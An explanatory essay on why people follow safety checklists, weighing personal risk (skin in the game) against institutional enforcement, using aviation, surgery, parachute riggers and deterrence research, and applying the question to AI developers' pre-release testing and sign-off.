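# Personal accountability and institutional enforcement as reasons people follow safety checklists

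## What a safety checklist is and what could make people follow it

A safety checklist is a short written list of things someone must do or confirm before a hazardous task goes ahead. Airline crews read one before take-off, surgical teams before the first incision, and nuclear plant operators during maintenance. *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, defines a checklist as a tool that makes a crew less likely to set up the aircraft wrongly. Gross, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, says that without a checklist a crew might miss a step because of distraction, fatigue, overload or complacency.

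The US Air Service had checklists by 1920. Degani and Wiener (1990) quote an item from them in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA. The usual origin story, however, dates from 1935. As *Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery* retells it, a new Boeing bomber climbed to three hundred feet at a US Army trial, stalled and crashed. Two of the five crew died, including the pilot, who had forgotten to release a lock on the elevator and rudder controls. Army pilots responded by writing a step-by-step list.

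A safety checklist works only if people carry it out, and trained people sometimes skip or rush it. It is not obvious why others follow it. One view is that people carry out a check when they would suffer personally for skipping it. Another is that they do so because an institution watches, corrects and penalises them. A third gives more weight to the design of the check and the working habits around it. The answer now matters to companies that build advanced AI, which have promised to test their models before releasing them.

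### Two forms of checklist

With a read-and-do list, a person reads each step and then carries it out. With a challenge-and-response list, the crew does the work from memory, in a practised sequence that pilots call a flow, and then uses the list to confirm the most important items.

In *Counterheroism, Common Knowledge, and Ergonomics*, Lewis, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2011) describe how pilots use a read-and-do list after an engine fire to confirm that they have completed the emergency actions. The standard check of anaesthetic equipment has the same form. Challenge and response suits routine events such as the moments after take-off, and Lewis and colleagues put the main surgical checklist in this class too. According to the aviation reference page *Checklists*, the cockpit uses both forms because emergency procedures often contain conditions that both pilots must assess and agree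 on, which a memorised sequence cannot accommodate.

For example, one pilot sets the flaps (the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed) during the flow. Later a pilot reads "flaps" from the card, both pilots look, and the one responding calls out the setting. Degani and Wiener see two safeguards in this procedure, since the crew goes over the aircraft a second time and two people look. A read-and-do list has no second pass, so an interruption halfway through can leave an item undone with no later check to catch it.

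The World Health Organization's surgical checklist (WHO, 2009) has 19 items, divided among three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the incision, and before the patient leaves the room. At the second pause, a coordinator, often a nurse, asks everyone to stop and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation, for example a hernia repair on the right side. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each answer. The coordinator can and should hold up the operation until the team has dealt with every step, and WHO warns hospitals that this may irritate colleagues.

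### The steps an AI developer takes

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such companies publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules on which risks they test for and what the results require. A pre-deployment check is any test, review or sign-off that a developer says must precede a model's release or internal use. Details vary by company, but the usual steps are:

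1. Capability tests, in which staff or outside testers find out whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.
2. Safeguard tests, in which testers try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring that should stop users from reaching those capabilities.
3. A written report on what the testers did, what they found and what remains uncertain. Developers often publish a version of it as a "system card".
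4. Sign-off, in which a named executive or a committee decides whether the results meet the framework's conditions.

Most of this resembles a read-and-do checklist carried out over days or weeks. Sign-off is the step closest to challenge and response, provided the person signing checks the results as well as confirming that a report exists.

### Compliance and fidelity

Compliance means someone has recorded or counted the check as done, while fidelity means someone did the check fully and attentively enough to catch the fault it is meant to catch.

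Degani and Wiener saw crews recite checklists without doing all the checks. They rode in the cockpit with 42 crews of one US airline, over 72 flights, without telling the crews what they were studying. Often the pilot flying gave the correct answer as soon as he heard the item, without looking at the control, especially when busy on approach. Some pilots read out the items without looking up from the card to cross-check their partner. Others called several items at once and got several answers back together. One flight engineer ran the list from memory for a whole trip while the card sat in a crack at the edge of his panel. Most of these checklists would have sounded complete to someone listening from behind the cockpit door. The observations come from one airline more than thirty years ago, so they show that this happens but not how often it happens elsewhere.

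To address this gap in surgery, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, in *Appendix F. Does Our Checklist Meet the Goals*, asks hospitals that adapt the surgical checklist whether staff will read every item aloud, without relying on memory, so that the whole team can hear. Readers of the surgical checklist trials need to check which of the two a hospital measured. The same gap can occur at an AI developer. Filling in every heading of a capability report is compliance, but if the testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts, they may have missed the ability they were looking for, and the report will look much the same.

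### Three sources of motivation

A person has a bodily stake in a check if skipping it could cause an accident that hurts or kills them. Imposed personal accountability means a named person can lose their licence, job, money or freedom over a skipped check. Institutional enforcement covers monitoring, inspection, correction and penalties by an employer, industry body or regulator.

Personal accountability and institutional enforcement overlap a good deal. Losing a licence hurts a pilot personally, but that stake exists because a regulator issues licences and can revoke them. Lawsuits are similar because they depend on a court; *On error management* names litigation and new regulation together as threats that follow a suspected error in both medicine and aviation. Institutions can also choose to withhold a penalty. Lewis and colleagues describe a US scheme under which a pilot who reports an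 unsafe event to NASA within ten days receives a reference number. If the FAA later takes up the case, the pilot can avoid a penalty by producing that number, as long as the mistake was inadvertent and not a crime.

An airline pilot faces all three. The pilot could be hurt in a crash, can lose a licence, and flies under a US rule that requires each airline to provide an approved check procedure and each crew to follow it. The FAA also wants instructors, check pilots and managers to reinforce adherence. Degani and Wiener include quality control over pilots by managers and regulators among the purposes of the checklist itself.

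This makes aviation's record hard to use as evidence for any one view. Lewis and colleagues put it at one passenger death per ten million flights, against one death caused by medical care for every one hundred to three hundred hospital admissions. Several things could contribute to the difference: pilots can die in their own crashes, airlines are more closely supervised, their equipment blocks or announces many errors, and hospital patients are often seriously ill before anyone treats them. The comparison cannot separate these causes. Better evidence has to come from settings where people have one source of motivation without the others, or much more of one than another. Surgery is such a setting, because surgeons' mistakes don't put their own bodies at risk. Private flying is another, and Albright, in *Checklist Philosophy*, takes the 2014 crash of a Gulfstream jet at Hanscom Field in Bedford,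 Massachusetts, as a sign that some pilots deliberately skip checklists altogether.

### A decision rule

A simple rule puts the three sources on one scale. A person does the check when

c < pL + dS

The burden of the check on the person doing it, in time, effort and annoyance to colleagues, is c. That person's estimate of the chance that skipping the check causes harm is p, and L is the loss they would bear if it did. The chance of being caught is d, and S is the sanction that follows. Injury to the person counts as part of L. Enforcement raises d and sets much of S. Imposed accountability can be part of L or S. For example, a licence lost after a crash is part of L, while one lost after an inspection is part of S.

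The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a pilot believes that skipping one check carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash, and he values his own life at $10 million. Then pL is $10, and the check is worth doing if it costs him less than $10 of trouble. Suppose it costs $4 on an ordinary day and $12 on a rushed one. If nobody is watching, he does the check on ordinary days and skips it on rushed ones.

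Almost every skip passes without incident. Suppose each uneventful skip lowers his estimate of p by a tenth. After nine rushed days, pL has fallen to $3.87, which is less than the $4 cost on an ordinary day, so he now skips the check every time, even though the real risk hasn't changed. This is a routine violation, a departure from a rule that has become normal for a person or group. Now suppose an employer catches one skip in ten thousand and imposes a loss of $50,000, so that dS is $5.

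| Situation (invented figures) | c | pL | dS | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, no monitoring | $4 | $10 | $0 | Checks |
| Rushed day, no monitoring | $12 | $10 | $0 | Skips |
| Ordinary day after nine uneventful skips, no monitoring | $4 | $3.87 | $0 | Skips |
| Rushed day, with monitoring | $12 | $10 | $5 | Checks |

In this example enforcement prevents the first skip, so the slide never starts.

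This decline in p depends on an assumption about how people learn. A pilot who took the figure of one in a million from solid accident statistics should hardly revise it after skipping the checklist nine times without an accident. Even nine hundred such skips would lower pL only to about $9.99. Belief falls fast only in someone who was never sure of the figure or who gives his own short experience far more weight than it deserves. The believed chance of being caught can fall in the same way, because most skips that cause no accident also go unpunished. An employer can correct that belief by inspecting more often and more visibly, but it cannot correct p in a similar way because it cannot stage crashes.

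Some of what Degani and Wiener heard from pilots fits the rule. Crews on short routes run the checklists three to ten times a day, and pilots at one airline with 81 items on its lists from engine start to take-off worried about poor discipline. Long-haul crews run them once or twice a day, often before crossing an ocean with few places to land, and objected less to a long list. They have to make the effort less often, and they can picture the danger more easily. But Degani and Wiener interviewed only fifteen pilots, and tedium alone would produce the same pattern even if no one estimated a risk.

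The rule also gives institutions a reason to step in even when skipping a check could kill the person responsible for it. The pilot's $10 expected loss counts only his own life. With 150 passengers and each life valued equally, the expected loss from a skipped check is about $1,510 for everyone aboard. He may well care about the passengers, but the rule includes their deaths only to the extent that they would be a loss to him.

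Fidelity, or how faithfully a pilot carries out the checks, complicates the case for enforcement. Suppose the employer can hear whether the pilot speaks the words but cannot tell whether he looks. Speaking the words costs him $1 and removes the whole $5 threat. Looking properly costs a further $3 on an ordinary day and $11 on a rushed one, and its only benefit is protection from the crash, worth $10. On rushed days he therefore recites the list without looking. Those days pass uneventfully as well, and after twelve of them pL has fallen to $2.82. He then stops looking on ordinary days too, though the employer's records still show a completed checklist for every flight.

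### Forgetting and habit

The rule describes someone who decides whether to do a check, but many checks are missed without any decision. The Boeing pilot of 1935 had his life at stake and still forgot the lock. Degani and Wiener recount a 1983 Republic Airlines flight in which a knob came off the autopilot panel during take-off, and the distracted captain called for the climb checklist out of its normal order. The first officer worked through it while also handling a flap change and a radio call, and later wrote that he may have left the centre-tank fuel pumps off. Both engines stopped at 35,000 feet, although the centre tank held enough fuel for the rest of the flight. The crew restarted them at 12,200 feet and diverted to Las Vegas. A larger L or S would probably have made no difference, because the first officer thought he was doing the checklist.

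Habit causes a related failure. Many of the pilots whom Degani and Wiener interviewed recalled looking at a wrongly set control, seeing it in the right position because it had been there so many times before, and answering that it was set correctly. But repetition also protects crews. According to *Safety in Healthcare*, pilots carry out their flows in the same order every time, which makes them less likely to miss a step even when interrupted, and manufacturers add coloured messages and audible alarms for steps that crews still miss.

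## The case for personal risk as the driver

People who argue that personal risk makes professionals check carefully usually begin with pilots and surgeons. In the discussion under *Pilots Use Checklists. Doctors Don’t. Why Not?*, HealthBeat's author, Maggie Mahar, argued that a pilot who makes a mistake may well die along with the passengers, whereas in hospitals "only the patient dies". Flight crews, she wrote, therefore "take safety very personally".

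Mahar gave two other reasons for laxer checking in hospitals, neither of which involves physical danger to the staff. Hospital staff see death so often that one more does not strike them as a catastrophe, and it is often unclear whether an error or the illness killed the patient. In the decision rule c < pL + dS, a surgeon has a low pL partly because he will not die, but also because nobody may trace the death to the check he skipped. A pilot differs from him on both counts, which also makes the two professions harder to compare.

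The same post retells an account by the surgeon Atul Gawande of an intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital. For a month, nurses there watched doctors put lines into patients, and in more than a third of cases the doctors skipped at least one of five hygiene steps. This is roughly what one would expect of people in no physical danger themselves. The hospital then allowed nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step, and over the next year the ten-day rate of line infections fell from 11% to zero. The absence of physical danger to the doctors may help explain why they skipped steps, but the hospital solved the problem even though they were still in no danger.

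### Skin in the game

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013; published in a journal in 2014), the risk writer Nassim Taleb and the philosopher Constantine Sandis propose that anyone whose actions could harm other people should have to bear some of the damage. They regard this exposure as necessary for controlling hidden risks, though perhaps not sufficient.

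Their mathematics concerns a manager who takes a share of the gains, pays nothing towards losses, and loses the job after the first bad period. Over a long career the manager can expect to earn about

γ × E⁺ × F⁺ / (1 − F⁺)

Here γ is the manager's share of the gains, E⁺ is the average gain in a good period, and F⁺ is the chance that a period is good. The last fraction is the expected number of good periods before the first bad one. The formula leaves out the size of the eventual loss, so the manager can earn more by making losses rarer and much larger, even if the client ends up worse off on average.

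The figures below are invented. The manager takes a fifth of each gain and, in the last column, also pays a fifth of the loss.

| Strategy (invented figures) | Fund's average yearly result | Good years before the first loss | Manager's expected total, gains only | Manager's expected total, sharing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains $1m in 90% of years, loses $5m in the rest | +$0.4m | 9 | $1.8m | $0.8m |
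| Gains $1m in 99% of years, loses $150m in the rest | −$0.51m | 99 | $19.8m | −$10.2m |

A manager who isn't exposed to the client's losses earns eleven times as much from the strategy that ruins the client as from the alternative. Exposure to those losses makes the manager prefer the alternative. Taleb and Sandis add that a run of good years attracts more money, so the sums at risk grow until a loss occurs. They calculate that if nine periods in ten are good, growth in those sums of about 10% a period more than triples the manager's expected reward.

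Skipping a safety check saves a few minutes nearly every time and very occasionally causes enormous harm. An outsider who sees only uneventful days cannot tell a careful operator from a lucky one. Exposing operators to the harm is meant to stop them from saving time while someone else carries the risk.

The last column of the table also assumes that the manager can pay $30 million. People cannot lose more than they have, so personal risk deters them less when the possible harm far exceeds one person's wealth or life.

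Taleb and Sandis do not think inspection can replace personal risk. Their favourite example is the code of the Babylonian king Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. They call this "the best risk-management rule ever". The builder knows where he cut corners and can hide the weakness in the foundations, where an inspector is unlikely to find it. The threat of death gives him a reason to use that knowledge to make the house safe. The same reasoning applies directly to following a checklist faithfully, since often only the pilot knows whether he checked each item.

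But Hammurabi's builder faced imposed personal accountability, not injury from the collapse itself. A court and an executioner had to enforce it. Taleb and Sandis say willing individuals can adopt their heuristic by contract, without the state, yet their best example is a law. They also count reputation as exposure, so by their definition a surgeon who loses future patients after a visible mistake has skin in the game, even though he faces no physical risk.

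Exposure to risk could also work without changing anyone's motivation, by gradually removing careless people. Taleb and Sandis point out that bad drivers eventually remove themselves from the road, and that an unskilled forecaster who bets on his own predictions goes bankrupt. This process is very slow where accidents are rare. Suppose a pilot skips a check on five flights a day, 200 days a year, for 40 years, and each skip carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash. He has about a 4% chance of dying from it during his career. About 96% of such pilots retire with a clean record, and they may well have taught their habits to younger colleagues.

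Taleb and Sandis support their case with reasoning and examples, but they do not measure whether people with more at stake carry out checks more carefully. In a footnote, they mention evidence that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies can take more risk. Personal exposure increases how much someone stands to lose, but it does little for a person who has badly underestimated the probability of that loss.

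### Parachute packers

Taleb and Sandis say that mechanics should be ready to take random flights in the helicopters they maintain. The US Army has a similar practice for parachute riggers, the soldiers who pack and maintain parachutes. Every rigger is a qualified parachutist, and Estrada writes in *Spartan riggers ready for success* that tradition requires each of them to be ready to jump with any parachute that any rigger has packed. Trainees jump with a parachute they packed themselves, which Army recruiting material describes as a rite of passage. A soldier in the 5th Quartermaster unit told Kaiserslautern American, in *5th QM riggers paramount to Jump Week*, that being ready to jump at any time assures quality control.

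A rigger who may have to use any of the parachutes he packs, at any time, has a reason to pack all of them properly. If he knew in advance which one he would use, he could take care over that one and rush the others.

Still, his exposure is much smaller than a pilot's. One rigger told Air University's *Army parachute riggers strive for safe landings* that he packs 15 parachutes a day, every day until the unit has enough. At that pace, he would pack about 900 in a quarter with 60 working days. An officer or sergeant in charge of riggers told DVIDS, the US military's news service, that his riggers jump with a parachute they packed themselves at least once a quarter. If someone picked the parachute for one such jump at random, each of the 900 would have about a 1-in-900 chance of being the one the rigger used, while a pilot is aboard every flight he prepares. The practice may influence riggers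 more by reminding them what a jump feels like than through the odds of having to use any particular parachute they pack.

The Army does not rely on personal risk alone either. The supervisor who described the quarterly jumps also inspects a tenth of the parachutes each month. Air University counts 13 checks on each parachute, including one by a jumpmaster at the airfield. At Joint Task Force-Bravo, another US military unit, a second rigger inspects the work as the first one packs. None of these sources compares riggers who jump with riggers who don't, so the inspections could contribute as much to a good safety record as the jumping does. The riggers' personal risk also depends on institutional enforcement, since the Army requires them to jump.

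### Tsetis on executives who build AI

Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, a hair-growth supplement company, and now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, an October article in *Fortune*, Tsetis (2026) argues that executives at AI companies should face personal legal consequences when they knowingly endanger the public. He says fines on the company do not worry them enough because they are small relative to its revenue and value. Executives can make billions from a decision and lose nothing personally if it harms other people.

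Tsetis says his legal exposure at Nutrafol, where US law could hold company leaders personally responsible for product safety, kept him awake at night. His staff had a list of what to test, but, he says, "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list". He says this led him to push his teams to look for further risks, to make sure he heard about problems early and without their being played down, and to be more willing to delay or refuse when money was at stake.

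The most distinctive of these claims is that personal risk makes people look for dangers that aren't on the checklist. An inspector can check whether staff ran every listed test, but will struggle to penalise them for not thinking of another. Someone who fears the accident itself has a reason to look for any cause of it. This matters a good deal for AI, because developers cannot yet list every dangerous thing a new model might do.

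The claim about bad news is weaker. Tsetis would punish only leaders who know of serious risks and release a system anyway, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators. If knowing about a risk makes leaders liable, a cautious leader might avoid finding out. The penalty for underfunding safety teams partly addresses this, because leaders could not legally avoid bad news by cutting the budget of the people who find it. But a court would have to decide how much funding is enough, and even a well-funded team can learn which findings its managers don't want in writing.

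His evidence is his recollection of running one company, which he does not compare with supplement makers whose leaders worried less. His investments do not obviously bias him towards liability, because it would put the leaders of companies he partly owns at risk. However, he also expects it to win those companies public trust.

### When having to answer improves judgement

Tsetis assumes that people who must answer for a decision think about it more carefully. Psychologists have tested a milder form of this assumption, in which participants usually face an interview or lose a small bonus. They usually define accountability as the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not* notes that the consequences of a poor justification can range from scornful looks to the loss of one's livelihood or life.

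Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, asking when accountability reduces errors of judgement, has no effect on them or makes them worse. Tetlock later told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but that only carefully designed forms make them more critical of their own thinking. To have that effect, people need to know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect but whose opinions they don't know. They then try to anticipate objections from several sides, whereas people who know what the audience wants to hear can simply say it.

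People who commit to a decision before learning that they are accountable for it tend to collect reasons why they were right. Tetlock calls this "post-decisional bolstering". In an example from Fox and Staw (1979), participants put the most money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Having more to lose made them worse at changing course.

The kind of legal liability Tsetis proposes would meet some of the helpful conditions. Executives would know about it in advance and could not be sure what a court would think. It would help less once a company had announced a product, because an executive who had already defended the release would have a personal reason to explain away a bad test result.

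Another condition, according to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, is that accountability reduces bias only if people have been overlooking relevant information or not paying attention to how they decide. Someone who recites a checklist without looking at the controls is making that kind of mistake, so accountability could help.

### Answering for the process or for the outcome

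*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes process accountability, which is answering for how you reached a decision, from outcome accountability, which is answering for how it turned out. An airline uses process accountability when it asks whether the crew did each check properly, and outcome accountability when it asks only whether the aircraft arrived safely.

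Most of the experiments that Patil and colleagues review favour process accountability. It made people less likely to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent a lot on it, improved their estimates of probability, and led them to search for more information. One explanation is that people under outcome accountability know they must be right but get no guidance on how. They also feel more stress, which makes their thinking more rigid. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes a simulated investment task in which Pitesa and Thau found that participants who expected to explain their outcomes made more risky choices that would profit themselves at the client's expense, while those who expected to explain their process made fewer.

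A bodily stake is pure outcome accountability, because a crash kills a pilot whether or not he followed a sensible procedure. Hammurabi's rule also depended only on whether the house fell. If the laboratory results carry over, these best-known cases of skin in the game use the less effective kind of accountability. However, Pitesa and Thau's participants did not have to share the client's losses, so their experiment does not refute Taleb and Sandis.

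The laboratory results may not carry over to checklists. Patil and colleagues point out that participants under process accountability usually did not know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think broadly. With a checklist, everyone knows the approved procedure and may just conform to it. The experimenters also often interviewed people under process accountability about their process, which signals respect, but sometimes gave people under outcome accountability only a bonus.

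Outcome accountability also has some advantages. In an experiment that Patil and colleagues recount, Arkes and colleagues gave people a rule for making predictions. Participants who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to stick to the rule and looked for something better. Tsetis praises this behaviour when the list is incomplete, but a pilot does the same thing when he decides that an item on the list is a waste of time.

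More recent work gives less reason to expect a large effect from either process or outcome accountability. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that neither reduced people's tendency to judge conduct more kindly when it served their own interests. However, the study measured moral opinions, which are quite different from checking equipment.

### A named person with something to lose

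Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues try to combine personal risk with process accountability in *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026). They argue that nobody controls advanced AI unless an identifiable person can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. They add that this person must also have something to lose by failing to act.

Under this proposal, every consequential decision would have a named person responsible for it, including early decisions such as which incidents to class as minor. Before anyone acts, a written record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the decision could still be undone. Someone would add the outcome afterwards. If the person in charge overrode a warning, the record would name them. The public would see a summary without the names of the people who objected, so that junior staff could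 speak up safely.

If something then went badly wrong, public reviewers would judge the decision rather than the outcome. They would check whether the decider disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would be defensible. Rosenbacke and colleagues fear that judging by results would lead deciders to act like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing very sick patients.

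They also see limits to exposure. Too much of it leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and with too little, "the name is decoration". They think judging the process reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It also gives up part of what Tsetis hoped for, because a manager can satisfy a process review by documenting the known risks thoroughly, without worrying about the unknown ones.

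Besides the named person, they want an outside supervisor who can halt training or release, and published figures for how long each model took to build and to check. They evidently do not expect personal risk to be enough. They describe the common remedy in older industries as "a person with something to lose, placed at a defined point in the process", and give the airline captain as one example. But they also cite the 1977 collision at Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history, where a captain with as much to lose as anyone aboard did not listen to his co-pilot's doubt.

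Rosenbacke and colleagues say their fifty historical examples are illustrations and do not show that the measures would work for AI. Three of the four authors develop tools for this kind of decision review.

### What the view predicts

If personal risk is the main reason people carry out checks, the evidence should show the following:

1. People whose own lives depend on a check rarely skip it, even when nobody is watching. Frequent skipping among such people would count heavily against the view.
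2. Among people under similar supervision, those with more to lose check more carefully.
3. Personal risk improves fidelity more than compliance, since going through the motions can satisfy an inspector but cannot prevent a crash.
4. Supervision alone does not produce attentive checks from people with little at stake. If it does, exposure is not necessary in the way Taleb and Sandis claim.
5. When the law makes individuals answerable, leaders hear about problems sooner. A fall in reporting after prosecutions would suggest the opposite of what Tsetis describes.

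The fourth prediction is hard to test because Taleb and Sandis count reputation as exposure. Almost everyone who works has a reputation, so a defender could always find some exposure after the fact. The test is fairer if exposure means only a risk of bodily harm or a penalty on a named person, and if it is large enough for that person to notice.

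## The case for institutional enforcement as the driver

Workers doing routine jobs respond more to their supervisors' pressures and rewards than to the danger they are in. Zohar and Erev (2007), in *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour*, call this an apparent paradox and attribute it to people giving too little weight to harm that is delayed, harm that is rare or uncertain, and harm that falls on others. The harm from a skipped safety check usually fits at least two of these descriptions. The core of the case for enforcement is that an institution can correct for all three tendencies by imposing a small, prompt penalty on the person who skips the check.

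### Why danger alone teaches so little

In *On the Value of Alert Systems and Gentle Rule Enforcement*, Roth, Plonsky and colleagues (2020) tested the point with an online game about behaviour in a pandemic. Groups of four made 60 choices each between a responsible and a reckless option. The responsible option gave 0 points. The reckless option gave 1 point 98% of the time and lost 60 points the other 2%, an average loss of 0.22 points per choice.

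In one version of the game, choosing responsibly protected a player completely, whatever others did, yet players chose responsibly only 9% of the time. In another version, players who chose responsibly could still lose 60 points if anyone in their group was reckless, but the game deducted 1.2 points for every reckless choice. Players of that version chose responsibly 85% of the time.

Another version of the game suggests that the penalty's frequency mattered more than its average size. Players lost 1.2 points after 95% of reckless choices but gained a bonus of 24 points after the other 5%. On average, this made recklessness slightly more profitable than it was without enforcement, yet players chose responsibly 60% of the time.

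Roth and colleagues think people tend to pick whatever worked best in a few similar past experiences. A random sample of five has only about a 10% chance of including a 2% event, and about a five-in-a-million chance of including a one-in-a-million crash. The players in this game could read the exact odds on the screen, which strengthens the account of how a pilot gradually starts skipping checks. That account no longer seems to require the pilot to be unsure of the accident risk, p, in the decision rule c < pL + dS. A pilot who knows the accident rate might still act as if it were zero.

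However, players earned only $3.35 on average and risked losing 60 points, not their lives. The game shows that people can neglect a rare loss they know about, but not that they would neglect a fatal one to the same degree.

The problem is worse when the harm falls mostly on others. The pilot in the invented example had a $10 stake in a check worth about $1,510 to everyone aboard, and a surgeon has no physical stake. Roth and colleagues also ran a version in which one player's recklessness exposed the whole group to the 60-point loss, with no penalty for the reckless player. Players chose responsibly 9% of the time, the same as when they could hurt only themselves, so the danger to others made no difference overall. They may have cared a little at the start, since 28% chose responsibly in the first round, against 15% in the other version, but that gap could be chance.

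A pilot in a hurry is also more likely to skip the check, because its cost is immediate and any accident would come later. If haste makes the hypothetical pilot give a crash half its usual weight, pL falls from $10 to $5, and he skips any check that costs him more than $5.

Institutions often create the hurry that leads staff to skip checks. The US National Academies link many rule violations in public transport to the pressure of keeping to a schedule. They also say that employers tend to reward staff who finish a job without incident, even if they took shortcuts, and to discipline them only after an accident. This reinforces what staff may learn from an uneventful flight, that skipping a check does no harm. Enforcement counters that lesson only if it responds to skipped checks even when nothing goes wrong.

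### Deterrence theory

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking a rule as a choice like any other. A person breaks it if the expected benefit is greater than that of doing something else. Leaving accidents aside, and using the letters of the decision rule, someone skips a check if

d × U(c − S) + (1 − d) × U(c) > U(0)

U is how much the person values a gain or loss. Someone who skips the check saves the trouble of doing it, c, but with probability d an inspector catches them and they face the sanction, S. If U is proportional to money, the expression reduces to c > dS, which is the enforcement half of the decision rule.

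For people indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing $50,000 deters them exactly as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing $50. Detection requires paying inspectors, while a fine only transfers money. Becker therefore concluded that the cheapest policy for such people is to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily. The argument is stronger for people who dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin frightens them more than a frequent small fine.

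Becker knew that judges and others with experience of the courts believed that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. His theory was consistent with this only if offenders liked taking risks.

The evidence since then has mostly supported the judges. Nagin's review of crime research, *Deterrence* (2013), found that changes in police presence consistently deterred crime, while lengthening already long prison sentences had at most a modest effect. *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) also reported far less evidence for an effect of severity than for an effect of police.

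In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin describes the studies he finds most convincing. Two of them looked at young Americans reaching the age at which they are tried in adult courts and face much harsher penalties. In one, young men's estimates of their risk of jail for stealing a car rose by about five percentage points, but neither study found convincing evidence that offending fell. A Californian law that threatened at least 25 years in prison for a third serious offence reduced arrests among people with two convictions by about 20%, but its cost probably far exceeded its benefit. By contrast, in a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the near-certain prospect of a short time in jail was a powerful reason to pay.

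Nagin concludes that the deterrent is specifically the certainty of being caught, which is only the first stage of a process that continues through conviction and sentencing. Each stage has its own unpleasant consequences, and being caught can bring disgrace among friends and family whatever the court does. These consequences are necessary, because people would have no reason to comply if they were certain to be caught but nothing followed.

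Not all of this carries over to safety checks. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Justice Department, suggests that severe sentences deter weakly partly because offenders don't know the penalties. Airline pilots know fairly well what they could lose, so severity may matter more to them. More generally, the research on whether punishment deters individuals at all is largely inconclusive, according to *How to Punish a Corporation*, though it accepts that certainty matters more than severity.

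### Small penalties that almost always come

In *Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement*, Erev, Ingram and colleagues (2010) offer an explanation for the advantage of certain punishment that does not assume that offenders enjoy risk. They simulated people who learn mainly from their own recent experience. Breaking a rule saved each simulated person 2 points but lost them an average of 3 in fines, so someone who calculated correctly would never break it. The researchers varied the chance of detection and adjusted the fine to keep the average loss at 3.

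| Chance of detection | Fine if detected | Share of choices that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 points | 11% |
| 70% | 4.3 points | 16% |
| 30% | 10 points | 29% |
| 10% | 30 points | 54% |

Under Becker's simple case, all four rows should be the same. They differ because a simulated person who breaks the rule a few times at 10% detection usually gets away with it and learns that breaking it is worthwhile. By the same reasoning, the invented employer who catches one skip in ten thousand and imposes a $50,000 loss would deter very few pilots in practice, even though the expected loss under the decision rule is $5 for each flight on which a pilot skips the checklist.

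The risk of a penalty also depends on how many people break the rule. If an enforcer can deal with only one offender at a time, one person in a group of four who skips a check is certain to face a penalty, but if all four skip it, each has a one-in-four chance. Widespread compliance and widespread violation can therefore both sustain themselves. This may be why routine violations are so hard to remove once a whole workforce has adopted them, and it gives an institution a strong reason to respond to the earliest ones.

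Erev and colleagues tested two enforcement policies with 80 students, who learned the payoffs only by playing. In some groups, the enforcer could punish at most one violation per round. In the others, the enforcer punished every violation, up to the same total number of punishments, a limit that was never reached. Students broke the rule in 67% of choices under the first policy and 8% under the second. The second policy also required far fewer punishments, an average of 56 compared with more than 190, because students soon stopped breaking the rule.

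They also tried a version in real university exams. Supervisors normally drew a seating map as soon as the exam began, to support formal charges of cheating. In one of two rooms for each of seven courses, the researchers asked supervisors to wait 50 minutes before drawing the map, which freed them to watch the students and warn anyone looking at a neighbour's paper. Students in all seven of those rooms reported less cheating than students in the other rooms. Although the study measured only students' perceptions and not actual cheating, it suggests that paperwork meant to support severe penalties can get in the way of catching people.

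Mild penalties are also faster, since a quiet warning needs no hearing or appeal. NSI (2024) ranks speed second to certainty and ahead of severity, though Nagin regards the effect of speed on crime as ambiguous even in theory. For someone who will repeat the check in an hour, a prompt correction seems much more likely to help than a letter several months later.

### How a US airline is made to follow its checklists

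An airline crew works under several layers of enforcement, which differ in how often they operate and how much they can cost a pilot.

1. **Approved procedures.** The airline writes its checklists and the FAA approves the procedure. Because the crew must then follow it, anyone watching has a fixed standard to compare them with.
2. **Pilot certificates.** Nobody can fly for an airline without a certificate, and the FAA can suspend or revoke it. This is the largest formal penalty short of prosecution, and one of the rarest.
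3. **Recurrent checks.** Pilots return regularly to a flight simulator for training and testing, captains usually at least once a year. An examiner can stage an engine fire and see whether the crew uses the right checklist.
4. **Line checks.** A check pilot periodically watches a captain on an ordinary passenger flight. FAA inspectors can also ride in the cockpit.
5. **A second pilot.** A challenge-and-response list needs both pilots, so if either of them leaves it out, the other is there to notice.
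6. **Flight data monitoring.** Many airlines regularly analyse recorder data to see how crews actually fly. The recorder cannot hear the checklist, but it can show that the flaps were in the wrong position or that an approach was too fast.
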